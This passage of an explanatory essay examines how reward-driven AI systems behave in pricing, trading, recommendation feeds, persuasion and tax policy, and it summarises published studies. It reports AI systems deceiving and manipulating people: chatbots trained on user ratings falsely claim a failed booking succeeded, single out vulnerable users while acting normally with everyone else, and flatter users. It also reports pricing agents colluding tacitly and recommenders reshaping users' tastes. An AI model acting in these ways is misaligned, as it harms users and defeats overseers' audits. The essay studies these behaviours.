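The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station priced. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available. Because a station might adopt the software in response to changes in its local market, they used adoption decisions by the brand's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

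After fuel stations adopted algorithmic pricing, margins rose at those with competitors nearby but not at those with a local monopoly. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted it but rose by 28 per cent when both did, according to the working paper by Assad and colleagues. For a station that makes 8 cents a litre, that is an increase of a little over 2 cents a litre.

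Better demand forecasting doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should also help a monopolist or a single adopter. The pattern fits the idea that the two systems compete less with each other, but it doesn't show that they learned to do so. Software that matches a rival's price within minutes also makes undercutting pointless, and a programmer can write that rule in one line. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), also mention that stations using the same supplier's software might coordinate. The study is good evidence that automated pricing can reduce competition, but much weaker evidence about RL.

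### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without 850,000 periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each period, an agent received past prices and its own sales for up to 100 periods, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or of its competitor being a computer.

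In runs of 300 periods, or ten months if prices change daily, the agents reached prices above the competitive level. Prompt wording that a shop owner might regard as harmless affected how high prices went. Prices were substantially higher when the prompt repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability than when it mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. With the first wording, total profits came close to the monopoly level. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

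The agents' notes suggest a possible reason. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected pricing, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The agent then set higher prices. This is good evidence that the concern affects pricing, although the agents rarely wrote it down.

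Like the agents that fixed prices in Vending-Bench, these agents got their goal from a prompt, but they could not send each other messages. This is again weak evidence about RL, but a shop owner can reproduce the set-up in an afternoon. Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

### Trading

The objection that learning takes too long is weaker in financial markets. If two systems traded once a second, they would complete 850,000 periods in about ten days. Calvano and colleagues warn that their model doesn't carry over directly, because supply and demand work differently in these markets and traders usually have less power over prices.

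In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji model a market in which several speculators have private information about an asset's value, and each uses Q-learning to decide how much to trade. If they all trade aggressively, the price quickly reflects what they know and their profits shrink. In the simulations, the speculators learned to trade less aggressively and kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating.

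In their simulation, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two routes to this result, which correspond roughly to the two sides of the dispute over pricing. When other people's trading added little noise to prices, the speculators traded cautiously until a price movement suggested that one of them had traded too much, and then they all traded aggressively for a while. When noise was high, a few unlucky losses put them off aggressive trading, and they didn't try it often enough to learn that it was profitable. Both routes hurt other investors by making prices less accurate. Nobody has shown that trading firms' systems behave this way.

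In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that they profit from periods of market stress and then act to make such periods more likely. Suppose a system earns €1 million on a calm day and €5 million on a turbulent one, and a burst of selling would raise the chance of turbulence from 1 to 3 per cent. The selling would add 0.02 × €4 million = €80,000 to the system's expected earnings. Because its reward doesn't include other people's losses, the system gains from the selling whenever it costs less than that.

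The Bank was describing a possibility, not something that had happened. To learn such behaviour from experience, a system would have to cause or closely observe enough turbulence to connect it with its own trades, and real crises are rare. But a model could practise any number of times in a simulator, and a language model could have learned from its training text how traders profit from crashes.

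### Why shared software is a separate problem

Newspapers often discuss RealPage together with these experiments. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it used private lease data supplied by competing landlords to help them keep rents up. RealPage denied wrongdoing. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, it agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to set rents and to train its models on such data only once it is at least a year old.

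Raising rents this way doesn't require a system that learns by trial and error. A clerk with a spreadsheet could do it if every landlord in town sent her their figures and followed her advice. The case is therefore evidence about shared information and doesn't show that separate systems learn to coordinate.

| How prices rise | Example | Did anyone agree? | Is RL needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers fix prices and use software to carry out the plan | Poster sellers on Amazon, whom the US and UK authorities pursued in 2015 and 2016 | Yes | No |
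| Rivals share private data through one supplier | The allegations against RealPage | Disputed, and depends on what the users knew and accepted | No |
| Separate systems each learn to charge more | The simulations | Probably not | Yes, or another kind of learning |

*Artificial Collusion* concludes that authorities should for now suspect only software that carries out a cartel or that someone has written with collusive intent. This is sensible given where the proven cases are, but authorities might be missing coordination that algorithms learn by themselves, because it leaves no emails as evidence.

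### What competition law looks for

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A court can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, so Arunachaleswaran and colleagues slightly overstate American law when they describe it as requiring an express agreement reached by overt communication. But similar prices alone aren't enough to show an agreement. Two petrol stations on the same corner may lawfully watch each other's signs and charge the same high price.

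European Union and UK law cover "concerted practices" as well as agreements, which is broader but still requires some contact between the firms. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, a Lithuanian booking platform sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could treat agencies that knew of the message and didn't object as having taken part in a concerted practice. Two Q-learning systems exchange no such message. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors make a firm responsible for the prices its algorithm sets, so blaming the algorithm is no defence. But the guidelines don't settle whether separate learning is an infringement in the first place.

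American officials have a similar view of responsibility. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that a company can't claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

New state laws deal mainly with shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning those that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes it easier for claimants to start a case. Since December 2025, New York has restricted software that coordinates rents among landlords. Two shops that each train their own system on public prices would probably fall outside both laws.

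Legislators could go further and ban algorithms that threaten competitors, but that ban would not cover the coin-tossing shop. They could also ban high prices, but courts would then have to decide what a competitive price is in every market. Calvano and colleagues argue that algorithms are easier to investigate than human cartels in one respect, because an authority can demand the algorithm and test it in a simulation of the industry. The work of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso shows that such tests need care, because a regulator who saw only the price cut and the recovery would conclude that one seller was punishing the other, and might be wrong.

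### How a system learns what you will pay

A seller doesn't need a competitor's help to charge more if it can tell which customers will put up with it. A contextual bandit can learn this by trying different prices on similar people. Suppose the shop shows a lamp at €7 to some customers and €11 to others, chosen at random:

| Customers | Buy at €7 | Buy at €11 | Revenue per visitor at €7 | Revenue per visitor at €11 | Price the system learns |
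|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive from a price-comparison site | 40% | 10% | €2.80 | €1.10 | €7 |
| Arrive from the shop's own app | 40% | 30% | €2.80 | €3.30 | €11 |

The system can charge some buyers more without knowing what the lamp is worth to them. It needs only a detail that is correlated with buying at the higher price, such as an app, a postcode or a low phone battery. If that detail is also correlated with race or sex, the higher price can raise the question of disparate impact.

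Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, ran random price trials on a large scale. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative published tests in which 437 volunteers in four cities looked up the same groceries at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was as much as 23 per cent above the lowest. Instacart said that the variation was random and didn't use personal data, and the tests produced no evidence to the contrary. The company stopped its price trials later that month.

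At the time, Instacart's random price trials were closer to the shop's first step, in which the system hasn't yet learned whom to charge more, than to the personalised pricing many reports described. The shoppers who paid extra bore the cost of the experiment, as the borrowers did in the lending example. A company that later wanted to set personal prices would run exactly this kind of trial, so the data could still be used for that purpose.

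### Who gains from personal prices?

Personal prices can make some buyers pay more, depending on the mix of customers. Suppose a shop sells a lamp that keen customers value at €12 and careful ones at €8. The shop has already paid for its stock and can charge only €7 or €11. With five customers of each kind, the best single price is €7, which earns €70, compared with €55 at €11. Charging keen customers €11 and careful ones €7 raises revenue to €90, and each keen customer pays €4 more. With eight keen customers and two careful ones, the best single price is €11, which earns €88. Personal prices then let the careful customers buy at €7, while the keen ones still pay €11.

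Whether customers gain therefore depends on what the single price would have been. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested this with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). They showed customers random prices, then used the results to set personal ones. Compared with the best single price, personal prices raised expected profit by 19 per cent. More than 60 per cent of customers got a lower price, but customers as a group were worse off because those who paid less gained less than the others lost. The customers were businesses buying a subscription, so the proportions could be quite different for groceries.

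Competition can also help customers. If two shops both know that a customer is likely to leave, each may offer her a discount. Pricing systems that have learned to avoid price wars would take away this benefit.

The laws in force mostly require disclosure. Since May 2022, EU rules have required online traders to tell consumers when a price has been personalised by automated decision-making. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires a notice beside the price stating that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. Neither notice has to show what other people pay, so a customer still can't tell whether she is paying less than they do.

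## Systems rewarded for attention, sales and votes

A pricing system usually treats people's tastes as fixed and learns how much they will pay. A system that recommends videos, writes advertisements or answers questions can change the tastes and opinions of the people whose responses determine its reward. It can therefore increase its reward by serving people better or by making them easier to please.

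### Two videos

Suppose a video app's reward is the number of minutes a user watches. Video X holds him for 5 minutes a day. Video Y holds him for only 4 minutes today, but it changes his tastes, so from tomorrow videos like it hold him for 9 minutes a day. The discounted returns are:

- X: 5 + 5γ + 5γ² + … = 5/(1 − γ)
- Y: 4 + 9γ + 9γ² + … = 4 + 9γ/(1 − γ)

A system that ignores the future (γ = 0) compares 5 with 4 and picks X. At γ = 0.9, X is worth 50 and Y is worth 85, so the system picks Y. It picks Y at any γ above 0.2, because Y yields one minute less than X on the first day and four minutes more on every later day.

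The system can learn to change people without being programmed to do so. A Q-learning system would raise its estimate for Y because users who saw Y watched more afterwards. In the imaginary shop, looking further ahead discouraged the system from teaching customers to wait for discounts, because that habit reduced the reward. In the video example, the new taste increases the reward, so looking further ahead encourages the system to create it.

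The number of minutes doesn't show whether the change is bad. Y might be the user's first astronomy lesson or first film about a conspiracy, and they might be grateful for either.

### Simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested recommenders on simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. An RL recommender that maximised engagement over a long period drove the users' tastes towards a single point. A recommender that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree.

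People's tastes also change without a recommender. To allow for this, Carroll and his co-authors estimated how each user's tastes would have developed if the app had shown random items, and called this the natural shift. They then measured how far a recommender had moved someone:

D = Σ (uₜ · xₜ − nₜ · xₜ)

Here xₜ is the item the user chose at time t, uₜ is his actual tastes and nₜ is his natural tastes. Each product is how much the item would engage someone with the tastes in that product. Suppose the user would watch videos like Y for 4 minutes a day if his tastes had developed naturally, but he now watches them for 9. Each day after the first then adds 5 to D.

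On the paper's measure, the RL recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40 per cent worse than a recommender that the researchers had penalised for moving people away from their natural tastes. But the penalty would also discourage the astronomy lesson. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes flag harmless recommenders.

A real company can't observe its users' tastes, so the researchers trained a neural network on past choices to predict how tastes would develop under a new recommender. In the simulation, the network did almost as well as a method given the exact rule for how tastes changed. A company could run a check like this before launching a recommender. But the researchers chose the rule that the simulated users followed, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

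### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what a system should maximise when a person's preferences can change. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. His ratings total zero after two steps and 100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will therefore influence him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

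They prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences, where one action permanently switches him from the first to the second. If his average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings over a long enough period will always make the switch, because the gain continues while any loss from switching occurs only once.

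Using someone else's ratings isn't an option, so the designer has to choose among Bob's own:

| Which of Bob's opinions count | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His opinion at each moment | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist if it looks more than two steps ahead | Rewards making him easier to please |
| His opinion at the end | Turns him into one even if there is only one step | Ignores everything he wanted before |
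| His opinion at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one | Locks in his early preferences |
| Every opinion he could have, none of which may prefer that the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | May forbid almost everything |

Even relying on someone's first opinion can lead a system to change him. Carroll and his co-authors adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

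Shortening the horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third video, Z, has a misleading title. It holds the user for 7 minutes today, but he trusts the app less afterwards and watches for only 3 minutes a day.

| Video | Minutes today | Minutes on later days | Return at γ = 0 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Y | 4 | 9 | 4 | 85 |
| Z | 7 | 3 | 7 | 34 |

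When γ is 0, the system ignores future rewards and picks Z, the misleading video. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. Raising γ to 0.9 makes the system pick Y instead of Z.

The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Its authors remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

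### What an engagement feed selects

Most evidence from real social media is about simpler systems. In 2022 Gilbert and colleagues wrote that the large platforms relied mainly on static machine learning, though Google was developing recommenders that use RL. A typical feed predicts how likely a user is to like, share or reply to each post and puts the highest-scoring posts first. Such a feed is closer to the system with γ = 0 than to one that plans ahead.

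Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for their paper *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference in ratings between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings vary.

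| What users rated | Engagement feed compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the user's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| User's feelings about those opponents after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Whether the user wants to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Whether the user wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

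If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement feed would be angrier than about 68 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, but preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. Time spent was therefore a poor proxy for what users said they wanted, at least in politics.

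In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose which values their feed should promote, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in a feed ranked for engagement. 404 Media (2026) reported on a later paper that found X's feed put engagement above all else and showed more "ragebait" to people who said they were Democrats, though the reason for the difference is unclear.

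Ranking by what users say they want has its own faults. Milli and colleagues built such a feed from the same tweets, and it contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they reduced hostility a great deal without making the feed more one-sided.

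The study had only about twenty tweets per user to rearrange, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform might do better with its full supply of tweets. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A reward that scores each post separately may miss part of what people want. For example, fifty similar posts could each be worth reading but make a bad feed together. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults judged the balance of a whole feed and weighed competing aims, such as trustworthiness against relevance.

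### Do feeds change attitudes?

Feeds have a clearer effect on what people read than on what they believe. In 2023, Guess and colleagues reported that replacing the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram with chronological feeds did not significantly change affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the American presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and a browser extension moved them up or down the feed. Showing people more or fewer of these posts changed their feelings towards the other party by two points on a 100-point scale. According to The Decoder, the researchers compared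 this to about three years of ordinary change in the United States. Two points is a small change for one person, and a ten-day trial can't show whether the effect would grow or fade.

Another experiment assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankings across Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. The alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by a tiny 0.03 standard deviations on average. They also changed daily use of each platform by less than half a minute, so adopting them would probably have cost the companies little.

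Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found a larger effect on political opinions in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (participant count from Scimex, *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no change in party loyalty or affective polarisation.

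Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. In its summary of the paper, Nature Asia suggests this may be because the algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and people began to follow them. Users who return to a chronological feed still see posts from the accounts they follow, so turning off the algorithm doesn't undo its influence. The change resembles the effect of video Y, but nobody has shown that X's system learned to cause the change because doing so increased engagement.

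This result also makes the Facebook and Instagram experiment less reassuring, because most of its participants had used the algorithm for years before researchers turned it off. Experiments that change a few thousand feeds also don't measure what happens when everyone's feed changes. If angry posts reach more people, writers may learn to write angrily, which would make even a chronological feed angrier. Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison misses this effect.

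Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which one feed gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and found that this feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and that they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### Copying the advertisement that wins

Language models can write messages as well as choose who sees them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics, write campaign speeches and post about the news. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the news article.

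For each item, a model wrote two drafts. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, who commented on the drafts and chose between them. The researchers trained the first model to imitate the more popular draft and, in a second version, also to predict the audience's comments. Neither version is full RL, because each model learned to copy selected examples in a single round of training, without repeatedly writing, getting a score and adjusting.

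Selection alone can spread a falsehood. Suppose 2 per cent of the shop's drafts contain a false claim, and a false draft beats an honest one 60 per cent of the time. Among the winning drafts,

share with a false claim = 0.02² + 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.6 = 2.4 per cent

If the model copies the winners exactly and the shop repeats the process ten times, the share of false drafts reaches about 11 per cent. If false drafts win only 40 per cent of the time, their share falls to 1.6 per cent after one round. The result depends on what the audience likes and whether it can spot the falsehood.

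El and Zou tested each trained model on 1,024 new items per task. Another model, GPT-4o, flagged the harmful texts. The gains in the last column are percentage points above 50 per cent, the score a trained model would get if it were as popular as the original.

| Harm | Model | Before training | After copying winners | After also learning comments | Gain in popularity (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
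| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 0.1, 0.5 |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | 6.3, 5.9 |
| Populism in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 2.4, 3.0 |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | 4.2, 4.9 |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 2.4, 3.0 |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | 4.2, 4.9 |
| Disinformation in news posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 5.4, 7.5 |
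| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | 2.8, 2.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in news posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 5.4, 7.5 |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% | 2.8, 2.4 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows, but from a low base in most of them. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 per cent after training to copy winning pitches, from 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Its pitches became barely more popular, so this isn't a clear case of trading honesty for sales. Llama's disinformation in news posts fell by up to 29 per cent while its posts became more popular.

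The abstract makes the results seem more dramatic, partly because it combines figures from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from the version of Llama trained only to copy winners, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent, while the 14.0 per cent figure comes from the version also trained on comments. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures, including a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, all come from one version of Qwen.

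The measures are also rough. The test for disinformation only checked whether a text contained numbers that weren't in its source. It correctly flagged a post that raised a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80, but it would also flag a true figure from another source and miss a lie without numbers. The test for populism looked for phrases such as "fight for the people", which many honest politicians use.

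The audience was also unusual because it included characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these characters with simple descriptions of age, sex, education and income, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average. Disinformation in speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

Real people preferred the product descriptions written by the Llama model trained on comments in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), close to the simulated result. But only 38 people made these choices, across 49 products, so the comparisons weren't fully independent. The check also covered only popularity, and only in sales. It didn't test whether people would have noticed the false claims or punished the seller later.

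### Persuasion and accuracy

In experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked about political issues with one of 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing the prompt did so by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little.

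One of the training methods also worked by selection. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how persuasive people would find a reply. At each turn, the language model wrote at least a dozen candidate replies, and the reward model picked one. The reward did not measure whether a reply was true, so the reward model could pick a false one if it sounded convincing.

The most persuasive prompt told models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but only about 62 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate with that prompt, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. In general, changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may run out of accurate ones. If so, a campaign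 could check the claims and lose little persuasive power, but a campaign rewarded only for votes has no reason to check them.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. This makes persuasion a realistic objective to optimise, though a campaign has to attract people before it can persuade them, whereas an experiment pays them to take part in a conversation.

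### Rewarding a chatbot for approval

A developer can ask users whether they liked a chatbot's answer and train the chatbot on their feedback. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If training has taught the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may ease her worries about her health and help her order fast food. Alice ends up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

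In ordinary training from human feedback, people compare answers after reading them, so an answer can win by influencing their judgement, for example through flattery. Wang and colleagues include agreement and politeness among the surface traits that such training tends to exaggerate. If an AI judge replaces the human raters, the model learns to produce answers that the judge rates highly.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some models learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. One told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his working week. When only 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

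A small group can have this effect because a model can respond differently to different people. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 20 of whom are easy to manipulate. When it gives good advice, 80 per cent of all users approve. When it gives harmful flattery, all 20 of the vulnerable users approve, but only 10 per cent of the others do.

| What the chatbot does | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 800 |
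| Harmful flattery for everyone | 118 |
| Harmful flattery for the 20, good advice for the rest | 804 |

The last approach scores highest, by half a per cent. A manager who looked at the total would see a slight improvement, and an auditor who sampled 30 users at random would have a 54 per cent chance of missing every user the chatbot harmed.

The users in this experiment were simulated, but OpenAI has described a related failure in a real product. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with RL on several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down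 ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose a system's main reward signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while a new signal based on users' ratings scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20 per cent of the reward, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer moves ahead once the ratings' share passes one third, even though both signals score the answers as before.

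OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company's own review. The update contained several changes, and OpenAI hasn't published a test that separates their effects. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make the flattery worse in some cases. Still, the episode is better evidence about RL than the shop simulations with prompted agents, because OpenAI had trained the model on the reward it suspected of causing the flattery.

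Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery.

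## Public policy chosen by a learning system

Citizens disagree about what a government should aim for, so the difficulty starts before anyone tries to measure success. The owners of a shop, by contrast, mostly agree on what they want, even if they can't measure it. Gilbert and colleagues remark that specifying a reward is often a public-policy decision, and taxation is a clear example.

### Two tax schedules

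Suppose a system has to choose between two tax schedules. Productivity is the total income people earn. Equality runs from 0, when one person has all the money, to 1, when everyone has the same amount.

| Schedule | Productivity | Equality | Productivity × equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Second | 80 | 0.7 | 56 |

A system that maximises output alone picks the first schedule, and one that maximises the product picks the second. Choosing the formula therefore settles a question that political parties contest in elections.

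Multiplying output by equality reflects a value judgement that a 1 per cent rise in either is worth the same. Someone who cares less about equality could multiply output by the square root of equality instead, which would give the two schedules scores of 70.7 and 66.9 and put the first ahead. More data about the economy can't show which formula is right.

### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, used the product as one of two objectives for a system that learned to set taxes. Their simulated economy had four or ten workers and ran as follows:

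1. Workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action costs some labour.
2. At the start of each tax year, a planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets. It can see what workers own and earn, but not how skilled they are.
3. At the end of the year, the software collects the taxes and divides the revenue equally among the workers.
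4. Each worker's reward is the change in its utility, which rises with money (by less and less) and falls with labour. The planner's reward is the change in social welfare.
5. After ten tax years the simulation restarts. The workers and the planner all keep learning by RL.

Social welfare was either the product of equality and productivity or a weighted average of the workers' utilities. The weights were inversely proportional to income, so a worker with 10 coins counted ten times as much as one with 100.

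Training the planner and the workers together is unstable because each change in taxes alters the workers' best behaviour. The planner therefore judges its taxes by behaviour that will soon change. High taxes early in training can also teach inexperienced workers that working is never worthwhile. To address these problems, Zheng and colleagues introduced taxes and the penalty for working gradually, and let the workers practise under random taxes before the planner began to optimise.

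They compared the result with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

marginal tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the value society places on an extra euro for people above a given income, relative to an extra euro for the average person. The number a describes how incomes are distributed around that level, and the elasticity e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. If a is 2 and e is 0.5, the rate is 44 per cent when G is 0.2 and 29 per cent when G is 0.6. Economists who use the formula therefore have to answer the political question too, but they give their answer as a single number that anyone can dispute.

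In a much simpler economy, where each of 100 workers made only one decision, the planner learned almost the same taxes as the formula gives. This is a useful check that the method works. In the economy with trading and building, the learned taxes did better than the formula:

| Workers | Gain in equality × productivity | Gain in weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

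Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticities in the formula and kept the one that worked best. With four workers, that was about 3, whereas a standard statistical estimate would have been 0.87. In the example with G at 0.2, those values give tax rates of 12 and 31 per cent. The two elasticities differ largely because the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on incomes of 204 to 510 coins led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, even though neither earned enough to pay that rate.

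Even the ranking of the simpler taxes depended on the objective. The Saez tax always beat a version of the US federal schedule on weighted utility, but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

With four workers, the learned schedule taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and the brackets on either side most lightly. Zheng and colleagues write that the simulation is too complex to explain such schedules intuitively, so a finance minister would struggle to defend one. They also state that their results aren't ready for real use. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which applied the method to an epidemic, likewise doesn't endorse using its learned policies in policymaking.

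### How the workers gamed the taxes

High earners in the simulation learned to lower their tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the tax is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 10 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total. One who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 40 + 10 = 50.

If the two rates are swapped, steady earnings are taxed 20 coins and uneven earnings 50, so the trick no longer works. US rates also rise with income, and Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under that schedule. The planner's schedule made the trick possible because its rates were lower above the middle brackets. That schedule still raised more revenue than the alternatives after these losses, because the workers had learned the trick during training and the planner could allow for it.

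The simulated workers couldn't hide income because the software recorded all of it. Paying tax was a constitutive rule in the simulation, but in a real country it is a regulative rule that people can break. Real taxpayers can also emigrate, set up companies or lobby for an exemption. A planner that has never encountered these responses can't allow for them.

### Votes as the reward

When people disagree about the objective, one answer is to let them vote. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to win the votes of people playing an investment game. In each round, one of four players received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of 10 or fewer. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players.

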